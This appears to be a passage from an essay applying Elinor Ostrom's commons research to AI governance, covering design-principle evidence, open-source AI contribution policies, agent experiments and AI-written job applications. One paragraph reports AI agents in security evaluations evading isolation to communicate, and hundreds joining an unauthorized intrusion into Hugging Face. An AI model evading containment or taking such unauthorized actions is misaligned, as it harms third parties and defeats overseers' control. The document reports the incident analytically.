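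### Databases of fisheries, forests and the ozone layer

Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University built the original common-pool resource database from the published studies that passed their screening. It covered the users' history, their rules-in-use, how much they harvested and the condition of the resource.

Published studies often omit facts that a later researcher needs, so the Indiana group also collected its own data. One of its databases covers more than 200 irrigation systems in Nepal. *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change* (Ostrom and Basurto, 2010) reports that systems run by farmers without formal training performed better on average than those run by government agencies.

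The International Forestry Resources and Institutions network (IFRI), founded in 1992, extended this approach to forests. Ostrom and Wertime describe a plan for research centers in different countries to monitor plant diversity, deforestation and the organizations that affect each forest. The centers follow the same protocols, so researchers can compare a forest in Uganda with one in Bolivia, but measuring the resource is still difficult. Wollenberg, Merino and colleagues (2007) reviewed the network's experience in *Fourteen Years of Monitoring Community-Managed Forests* and concluded, among other lessons, that it needed firmer agreement on how to measure a forest's sustainability.

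The Social-Ecological Systems Meta-Analysis Database (SESMAD) codes much larger systems, such as the Great Barrier Reef's marine park and the ozone layer. It began in 2010 with fourteen young scientists, all trained to code cases the same way. SESMAD's *Cooperation challenges in large, online-based collaborative projects* (2014) lists about 200 variables and examines whether theories based on small communities still hold at this scale. The unit of analysis is an interaction, such as a group of actors using a resource, and coders can attach any number of rules to each group. A similar structure could record how one company's coding agent interacts with many software projects, each with its own rules.

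### The evidence for Ostrom's design principles

This work is best known for the eight design principles that Ostrom proposed in 1990. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) gathered 91 later studies that tested the principles, directly or indirectly, and coded 77 cases from the more detailed studies. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven. For each case they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term, leaving a blank if the text was unclear.

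The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Principle | Cases with data | Successful when present | Successful when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 63 | 79% | 8% |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 42 | 71% | 36% |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| Benefits in proportion to what users contribute | 22 | 92% | 10% |
| Most users can help change the rules | 49 | 74% | 27% |
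| Someone monitors the users and the resource | 63 | 76% | 14% |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 96% | 20% |
| Penalties that start small and increase | 36 | 65% | 25% |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 42 | 76% | 25% |
| Government accepts the users' right to make rules | 51 | 68% | 30% |
| Several layers of organization | 51 | 68% | 36% |

For each principle, communities that had it succeeded more often than those that didn't. The association was statistically significant at the 5 percent level for every principle except layers of organization, and it was strongest for accountable monitors. In one pair of forests in Nepal, guards controlled logging in the community where households paid and supervised them, but in the other, where the local authorities paid the guards, people were taking too much wood by the end of the study.

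All three researchers worked at Indiana University and thank Ostrom for her feedback, so a reader might suspect bias in her favor. As a precaution, they recorded the view of a study's author when the coders interpreted the evidence differently. Two coders also rated each study's overall support for the principles from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the lower score if the two disagreed. Studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97, against 3.60 for those that discussed them explicitly. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the support came only from people who had set out to confirm Ostrom's ideas.

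### Which combinations go with success

Communities rarely adopt one principle alone, so *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of the 77 cases to look for combinations. It used a stricter definition of success: the resource had not deteriorated, and users had no serious problems with conflict or trust. By this standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed.

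Successful communities had 8.7 of the eleven principles on average, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. According to the paper, every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded. However, one of its tables gives success rates of 86 percent for irrigation and 83 percent for forestry among cases with "more than 9", so that category may include cases with exactly nine.

To study combinations of principles, Baggio and colleagues used *qualitative comparative analysis*, which applies logic to find sets of conditions that occur together with an outcome. The method needs complete information, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. They analyzed those 27, then analyzed all 69 twice, counting principles with missing data first as absent and then as present. Two principles, rules that suit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, stood out in all three analyses. Both were common in successful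 cases and rare in failures.

The importance of other principles seemed to depend on whether the resource moves. Clear rules about who may take part mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay put, such as forests. Reviewers can give their hours to any conference, so if this pattern held for peer review, limits on who may submit would matter more than monitoring. But that extension is speculative, and the fishery evidence is thin because information about whether monitors were accountable was missing for 13 of the 20 fisheries.

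Eleven principles that can each be present or absent allow 2,048 combinations (2¹¹), and 27 cases can cover at most 27 of them. So the finding that principles work together is better supported than any claim about a particular combination.

### Why the associations could mislead

Cox and colleagues also had missing data, and on average could use only about 44 of their 77 cases for each principle. A blank doesn't mean that a community had no such rule, since the original author may have been interested in something else. If researchers count only the principles they can find, a poorly documented community will seem less organized than it may have been.

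Selection bias is a problem here too, as it was in Ostrom's early counts of fishing groups. Scholars may prefer to study elaborate institutions that have lasted for centuries, which would exaggerate the value of rules, or well-organized groups that failed anyway, which would understate it. Baggio and colleagues took their cases from the earlier review, so they could not correct for this.

Coders also disagree. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues, 2016) describes how coders, generally three per case, coded the same 69 cases on 57 variables. Many of the chance-corrected agreement scores exceeded 0.65, but the usual minimum is 0.70. Coders found it easiest to agree about boundaries and hardest to agree about layers of organization. One team agreed on 67 percent of its judgments about overall success, slightly less than would be expected by chance.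 The coders settled their differences by discussion, which Ratajczyk and colleagues acknowledge may have favored people who argued more forcefully. They deserve credit for publishing these scores, which most similar studies do not report.

Even perfect coding would not show whether the rules caused the outcomes. In a study of 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The guards had probably not caused the damage, since villagers were more likely to hire them when a forest was already in trouble. A third factor can also produce both the rules and the success. Singleton and Taylor argue that people can create good institutions because they depend heavily on one another. If so, copying those institutions elsewhere might achieve little.

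Another problem is that coders usually take both the rules and the outcome from the same text. An author who knows that a forest is thriving may describe its guards more favorably. Independent measurements of the forest, like those IFRI collects, reduce this risk.

### Coding AI policies with an AI model

The nearest equivalents for AI delegation are datasets of open-source policies, such as the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues classified. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, studied 209 projects and focused on the reasons for their rules. They combined 118 projects from Hora and Robbes's earlier study with 106 from a volunteer-maintained list; 15 projects appeared in both.

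Robles and German first coded twelve randomly chosen policies by hand, until they found no new characteristics. They turned the characteristics into a template and gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with each project's policy. The agent's answers mostly matched their own on the twelve test projects, but some were wrong, particularly on whether a project permitted, regulated or prohibited AI. They therefore treated its output as a draft and checked every case by hand.

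This is a sensible way to save time, but people who check the AI's answers are not coding independently. They may accept a plausible answer or overlook a rule that the AI missed. Robles and German describe the match as close but give no agreement score. A stronger test would have people code a random sample without seeing the AI's answers.

The table shows how many projects gave each of the main reasons.

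| Reason | 42 projects that prohibit AI | 34 projects that regulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Quality of the code | 33 | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Trust or dialogue between people | 15 | 14 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |

The two groups share most of their worries, but the projects that regulate AI differ in that all 34 accept it if contributors understand their work. Projects that simply allow AI gave no reasons for doing so.

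Robles and German also explain why Matplotlib, NumPy and several other projects accept AI-written code if contributors disclose it, but forbid AI-written descriptions of bugs. Automatic tests can catch much bad code, but somebody has to spend time trying to reproduce an invented bug before they can tell it from a real one.

The two source lists give very different impressions of open source. In the list drawn from popular projects, 69 percent allowed AI, while in the volunteers' list, 36 percent prohibited it. Robles and German, who were looking for a wide range of views, therefore warn against using their figures to estimate how common each position is.

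Most projects that prohibit AI cite the burden on maintainers, but the dataset contains no measure of that burden, so it can't show whether a ban reduces it. Most research on AI policies has the same gap. ICML's randomized comparison of two review policies did measure scores and decisions, but not whether reviewers would volunteer again. A commons researcher would expect data on the resource as well as the rules, such as fish stocks in a fisheries database.

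### A study that would measure the resource

The following design is a proposal for filling this gap in open-source software.

| Element | Proposed choice |
|---|---|
| Unit | One project over three months |
| Sample | 100 projects that adopted an AI rule and 100 that did not, all drawn from projects that were busy in 2024 |
| Main outcome | Share of reviewers who are still reviewing six months later |
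| Comparison group | Projects with a similar earlier rise in submissions but no such rule |
| Rules-in-use | Reasons that maintainers give when they close submissions, followed by short interviews |
| Agreement | Two people code independently, without seeing the outcomes |

Starting from projects that were active in 2024 keeps those that have since collapsed in the sample. Hora and colleagues required some activity in 2026, which suits a study of current policies but excludes projects whose maintainers had already abandoned them. Projects with and without an AI policy also need to be sampled separately. If about 12 percent of projects have a policy, a simple random sample of 200 would include only about 24 of them.

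Whether reviewers stay reflects the condition of the resource more closely than queue length does. Queue length is easy to count, but a project that closes every unread submission after three days will have a short queue even if its maintainers are miserable. Reviewers also leave because they change jobs or have children, but this should affect both groups.

The comparison group matters because projects, like the Indian villagers, may adopt rules when they are already in trouble. Suppose the share of reviewers who stay falls from 80 to 70 percent in projects with a new rule, and from 80 to 60 percent in similar projects without one. A researcher who looked only at the first group would conclude that the rule had failed, but the comparison suggests that it kept 10 percent of reviewers from leaving. Detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent takes about 350 reviewers per group under the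 usual statistical standards. With five reviewers per project, each group needs about 70 projects, or about 100 if reviewers on the same project have a modest tendency to leave together.

Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. If 40 of a foundation's projects wanted the same rule, the foundation could get a fairer comparison by drawing lots to decide which 20 adopt it six months before the rest.

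To code rules-in-use, which written policies may not reveal, the coders could read 30 closed submissions from each project. They would record the reasons maintainers gave and whether contributors accepted them, with separate codes for "no such rule" and "not mentioned". An AI model could extend the coding to thousands of submissions if its codes agreed well enough with those that people had assigned independently on a sample. Questions with a chance-corrected agreement below 0.70 would need rewriting before anyone relied on the answers.

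This design cannot test rules that no project has adopted, which excludes some of the most interesting ones. For example, the rule that people should contribute in proportion to how much they benefit had some of the strongest support in the commons studies, but none of the countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found requires people who submit patches to help with reviewing.

### Matched populations of AI agents

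Researchers could try such rules on AI agents first. Törnberg proposes giving populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources while varying only their rules. One population might use his system of review credits, while another reviews voluntarily. Researchers could plant errors in the papers and count how many each population catches. They would separately assess whether the agents stick to their authorized objectives, because a rule could improve a population's output while making the agents harder to control.

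Such experiments would solve several problems with case studies. Because the researchers assign the rules, a struggling population can't adopt stricter ones in response to its troubles. Complete logs would leave fewer missing values. Researchers could also test every combination of rules, which they can't do with a collection of villages. Five rules that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, so running each one 20 times would take 640 runs.

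However, the agents may not stay within the experiment. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Around 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Törnberg wants to study this kind of unplanned cooperation. But if agents in one population could contact those in another, the two populations would no longer be separate cases.

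A larger problem is that the results might not apply to people. An agent does not give up free time to review bad patches, as a volunteer does, and instructing it to act like a tired volunteer would mainly show how the model portrays one. The results may not even apply to other models, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several models and again after major updates.

Agent experiments could still be useful for communities that include both people and agents. If agents in an experiment with a credit scheme wrote hundreds of empty reviews to earn the right to submit, a software project could fix that loophole before its volunteers encountered it. To learn whether the volunteers would stay, researchers would have to include human reviewers, perhaps by paying people to review agents' patches under two sets of rules for several weeks. But paid reviewers may tolerate more than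 volunteers, and few experiments would last long enough for anyone to burn out.

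## Diagnosis instead of standard remedies

If an experiment showed that review credits kept volunteers reviewing, other communities would probably copy the scheme, including some whose problems have nothing to do with a shortage of reviewers. Ostrom spent much of her later career arguing against this habit. *Going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies, 2007) defines a *panacea* as one type of governance, such as government ownership, private property or community management, that people apply to every environmental problem.

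### One coast, two fisheries

*A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, 2007) compares two fisheries in Maine. The state's lobster stock crashed in the 1920s and 1930s but recovered, and by 2000 Maine was selling $186 million worth of lobsters a year. In the 1980s, harvesters stripped the same shore of green sea urchins. Both groups were free to make their own rules. The lobster fishers had lived in their harbors for generations and knew whom they could trust. The urchin harvesters came from elsewhere, sold to exporters, and had taken most of the stock before local officials paid much attention. Community management could not simply be copied from the lobster fishery to the urchin fishery, because there was no community to manage the urchins.

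Government control has a similarly mixed record there. In the 1870s Maine banned the harvesting of egg-bearing lobsters, and many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters anyway. In 1948 the state made it illegal to sell any lobster with a V-shaped notch in its tail. Fishers soon began notching the egg-bearing females they caught and throwing back those that others had notched. The two laws had the same purpose, but a notch lasts for two or three molts and nobody can scrub it off.

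Private property works well for cattle because owners can brand them. But a fish in the open sea belongs to whoever catches it, so every fisher has a reason to catch it before someone else does.

Ostrom concludes that an analyst should find out which variables matter in a case before recommending anything. She does this for Hardin's pasture by reducing it to five assumptions: a finite pasture, no governance, animals that their owners can identify and sell, many users, and users who each pursue their own short-term gain. Where conditions like these hold, his prediction of overuse is good. The fishing fleets she calls "roving bandits", which empty one coast and move on to the next, fit it almost exactly, but Maine's lobster fishers don't.

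### Licensing, markets and communities in AI policy

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts proposals for governing AI into state regulation, markets, and collective management by the people who depend on a resource. Each approach suits some problems very well.

Licensing makes most sense for the most powerful models. Few companies can train them, and an accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk. A government can also find the computers used to train them. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Garrido-Merchán, consider computing power the easiest part of the AI supply chain to govern because it is detectable, measurable and made by very few manufacturers. These reasons mostly don't apply to a programmer who runs a downloaded model on a laptop.

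Markets and property rights work best when the person who makes a decision also pays for it. If a company's own staff review the code its agents write, the company has a strong reason to compare the reviewers' wages with the value of the patches, and no regulator has to work out how many patches are too many. It has much less reason to save the time of volunteers who review its patches to someone else's project.

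Community governance suits groups whose members understand the resource, can talk to one another and can exclude people who break the rules. Many software projects nearly meet these conditions. But a community may protect its members at the expense of everyone else. For example, if AI companies jointly made all the safety rules for AI, they might agree on rules that were convenient for themselves.

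These categories also hide useful combinations. Maine's fishers notch lobsters, and the state can prosecute anyone who sells a notched one. BLOOM, Garrido-Merchán's main example of a collectively built AI model, came from an open collaboration of researchers who used a publicly funded supercomputer.

### When the design principles become a blueprint

Ostrom's design principles can themselves be treated as a panacea. McGinnis recalls in *The IAD Framework in Action* that she always presented them as conjectures that needed further analysis and revision. The principles tend to accompany success in the coded cases, but this doesn't show that a struggling community would recover if it adopted the ones it lacks.

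In *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, Polski and Ostrom warn against using a successful policy as a blueprint. They advise analysts to understand the information and incentives that made the policy work, the information and incentives in the new setting, and how well the two match. Three 2026 proposals for governing AI meet this standard to different degrees.

Garrido-Merchán rates how developed existing institutions are for each of the 40 combinations of five kinds of resource (data, computing, models, knowledge and energy) and the eight design principles, and calls the result "a map, not a measurement". The map can help hospitals that plan to train a model together, for instance, see that similar groups often have no penalty short of expulsion.

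The article goes further by treating the emptiest parts of the grid as priorities for new institutions. Some cells may be empty because nobody needs them. For example, a set of test questions that anyone can download has little need for penalties against its users. Garrido-Merchán also concludes that durable AI commons combine several kinds of resource, but this mostly follows from the ratings. No institution with one kind of resource scored well on all eight principles, so any that did would have to combine several. The ratings don't show whether these combinations last longer, and most are too young to tell. Garrido-Merchán is more careful about openness, rejecting it as a cure-all because a company can release a model while keeping the data and computers that produced it.

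*Governance by Design* uses a different checklist, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that every viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. The paper prefers this scheme to IAD because IAD concentrates on particular configurations of rules instead of covering every function systematically. For diagnosis, though, that narrower focus is an advantage. The paper checks the network of agents built on OpenClaw against 64 yes-or-no items and finds at most 19 percent of them, or about 12. It then interprets a data breach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a symptom of missing institutions, but poor security at one company could explain the breach equally well. The paper reports similar gaps across other infrastructure for AI agents, and if every system scores low, a low score can't explain why only some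 suffer breaches. The paper does describe its scheme as a design specification and not a prediction of behavior.

*Institutional AI* relies more directly on Ostrom. It proposes software that monitors agents and penalizes them for breaking published rules, and it claims the approach should transfer between domains because Ostrom found the same principles at work in fisheries, forests and digital commons. But it also says no single penalty scheme suits every domain. A market may need a scheme with several steps to distinguish price experiments from collusion, while harmful content may need immediate removal.

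The details vary, but the remedy is always detection and punishment. The proposal's central condition is that the penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. As with ICML's ban, this is enough only if detection is certain. With a 2 percent chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 50 times the gain. Some shared losses also involve no violation to punish. The paper does suggest a good way to test its claim, by moving a set of rules from one domain to another and measuring how much worse they perform.

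### McGinnis's ten steps

McGinnis wrote a ten-step guide to IAD for students. The right-hand column below applies the guide to AI-written job applications, a case McGinnis does not discuss.

| Step | Job applications |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a puzzle to explain or a policy to assess | Why did employers stop rewarding carefully tailored applications? |
| 2. Write down two or three rival explanations | The applications became uninformative, employers had too many to read, or ability came to matter less |
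| 3. Pick the central action situation | An employer chooses among applicants for one job |
| 4. Go through the IAD categories | Workers, employers and a hiring platform; limits on applications; text that takes seconds to produce |
| 5. Follow the information | The platform knows who used its AI writing tool, but employers don't |
| 6. Find adjacent action situations | The platform decides to offer the tool, and AI companies release better models |
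| 7. Keep those that help to separate the explanations | The launch of the tool |
| 8. Compare how the situations connect under each explanation | The tool could make applications less informative, more numerous, or both |
| 9. Find the point where a change would matter most | What an employer can learn before hiring |
| 10. Choose cases and methods for closer study | Compare applications before and after the launch |

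McGinnis illustrates the steps with *Governing the Commons*, where the central situations are using the resource, maintaining it, making rules and monitoring. In hiring, the resource is the credibility of written applications. Workers use it, but no one has the job of maintaining it. The platform makes the rules and can monitor how long applicants spend. It also sells the memberships that include the AI tool, so it has a financial reason to encourage workers to use the tool.

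### What happened to applications on Freelancer.com

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can reveal ability. Suppose a tailored job application is worth 20 minutes of work to any applicant, and a good programmer can write one in 10 minutes while a weak one needs 30. Only the good programmers will send one, so employers can use it to identify them even if they don't care about the prose. If AI cuts the time to one minute for everyone, all the applicants will send one, and employers can no longer use it to tell good programmers from weak ones.

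Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. From late March 2024, the equivalent price cut was about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each point fell more steeply, from roughly $9 to $3. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher, and more effort predicted successful work. In the later period, a higher score no longer predicted success among hired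 workers.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without information from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. This probably overstates the change so far, because real employers still gave proposals some weight. The actual job completion rate in the later period was 99 percent of its earlier level. AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their jobs, an effect the simulation deliberately leaves out.

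In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing work on the same site over eight months of 2023. On April 19 the site gave members on some paid plans a button that wrote a tailored proposal. They compared workers with and without access and found that the tool made proposals more tailored. After its launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent, while the weight of a worker's reputation score in those replies rose by 22 percent. The share of jobs filled, the share completed and pay did not noticeably change.

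The 52 percent figure comes from comparing the periods before and after the launch, so other changes may have contributed, including the release of GPT-4 a month earlier. But the fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site.

The shared resource here is employers' belief that a tailored proposal took effort. It resembles a common-pool resource because the site can't easily keep AI-written text out, and each AI-written proposal slightly weakens that belief for everyone. The link between proposals written without the site's tool and replies also fell by 36 percent. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, so the loss to people who wrote their own proposals is uncertain.

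### Three explanations and how to separate them

Employers may have been overwhelmed by applications. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 before ChatGPT and 63 afterward, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. A third possibility is that employers cared less about finding able workers because AI could help anyone do the job. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

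| | Does tailoring still predict good work? | Weight on reputation | Would tailoring matter again with fewer applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals became uninformative | No | Rises | No |
| Employers had too many to read | Yes | Rises, because a score is quick to read | Yes |
| Ability came to matter less | No | Falls | No |

The evidence fits the first row best. Tailoring stopped predicting good work, which counts against overload, and employers gave reputation more weight, which counts against the idea that ability no longer mattered. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications after the tool's launch, so overload is unlikely to explain the fall they measured, though it may have contributed to the longer decline that Galdin and Silbert describe. One weakness is that the evidence on good work covers only people who got the job, and an employer who hires someone with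 a poor proposal has probably seen other strengths.

The site could settle the last column with an experiment that shows some employers a random 15 of their applications and others all of them. If overload is the problem, employers in the first group should start rewarding tailored proposals again. If proposals have become uninformative, showing fewer of them won't help.

### Why an open-source remedy may fail in hiring

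A refundable deposit could work for an open-source project because maintainers can read and test each patch, so people who write good patches can expect their money back. But an employer has to judge work that doesn't exist yet. If able applicants can't show their ability, a deposit deters them about as much as it deters anyone else. The deposit would also favor workers with long records on the site over newcomers, who sent about a fifth of the applications in the later period.

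Limits on submissions have a similar problem. When Freelancer.com launched the tool, it already limited free members to 6 applications a month and allowed up to 100 on the cheapest plan that included the tool. These limits may have held down the number of applications, but they did not keep proposals informative.

A short paid trial would address the cause more directly, since the employer would see some actual work. If the job allows AI, it doesn't matter whether the applicant used it in the trial. However, the average winning bid in the later period was about $108, so paying three applicants $20 each would add more than half to the cost. The same trial would be cheap for an employer filling a permanent post. It might also be more necessary there because first-time job seekers, as Cui and colleagues point out, have no reviews for employers to turn to.

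### Whether diagnosis predicts anything

Critics can object that a diagnostic framework lists so many variables that it predicts little. Ostrom cites another commons researcher, Arun Agrawal, who counted about 30 variables that theorists consider important, and her own list is longer. Even if each of the 30 could only be present or absent, there would be more than a billion combinations.

Ostrom replies that researchers don't need to measure all the variables. A clear question narrows the list, and a more specific variable matters only if it is part of a broader one that the researcher expects to affect the outcome. The hiring case needed very few variables, and these were chosen mainly using Spence's theory, not IAD. Both teams of economists also got their results without using McGinnis's steps. The steps helped modestly, mainly by requiring rival explanations and by drawing attention to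 the platform, which can see effort that employers can't.

A long list of variables also makes it easy to explain away failure. When a remedy doesn't work, an analyst can nearly always find some variable that was different this time. The best protection is to write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the results, but IAD doesn't require this.

### Whether there is time for it

Some risks may be too urgent for a long study. Suppose a remedy has a probability *p* of suiting the problem. If it does, it prevents harm of *L* a week, and if it doesn't, it adds harm of *H* a week. Acting before the diagnosis is finished is worthwhile if

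*p · L > (1 − p) · H*

With *p* at 30 percent, *L* at 10 and *H* at 2, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 1.4, so the group should act at once while it studies the problem. If a model could help someone cause a disaster, *L* is so large that restricting the model may be right even on weak evidence. For cover letters, *L* is small, and a hasty rule could easily do more harm than good.

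This reasoning assumes that people will drop the remedy if it turns out to be wrong. A one-month pause is easier to end than a licensing agency with staff and a budget. Ostrom suggests trying policies in one part of a system before imposing them on the whole, which limits the damage from a bad guess. A partial trial works less well when the danger can spread from any part the policy doesn't cover, as it could if one country restricted a model that anyone could download elsewhere.

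Urgency is also a reason to check whether a quick remedy is working. Maine banned the harvesting of egg-bearing lobsters about fifty years before the stock crashed, but fishers could evade the ban by scrubbing off the eggs.
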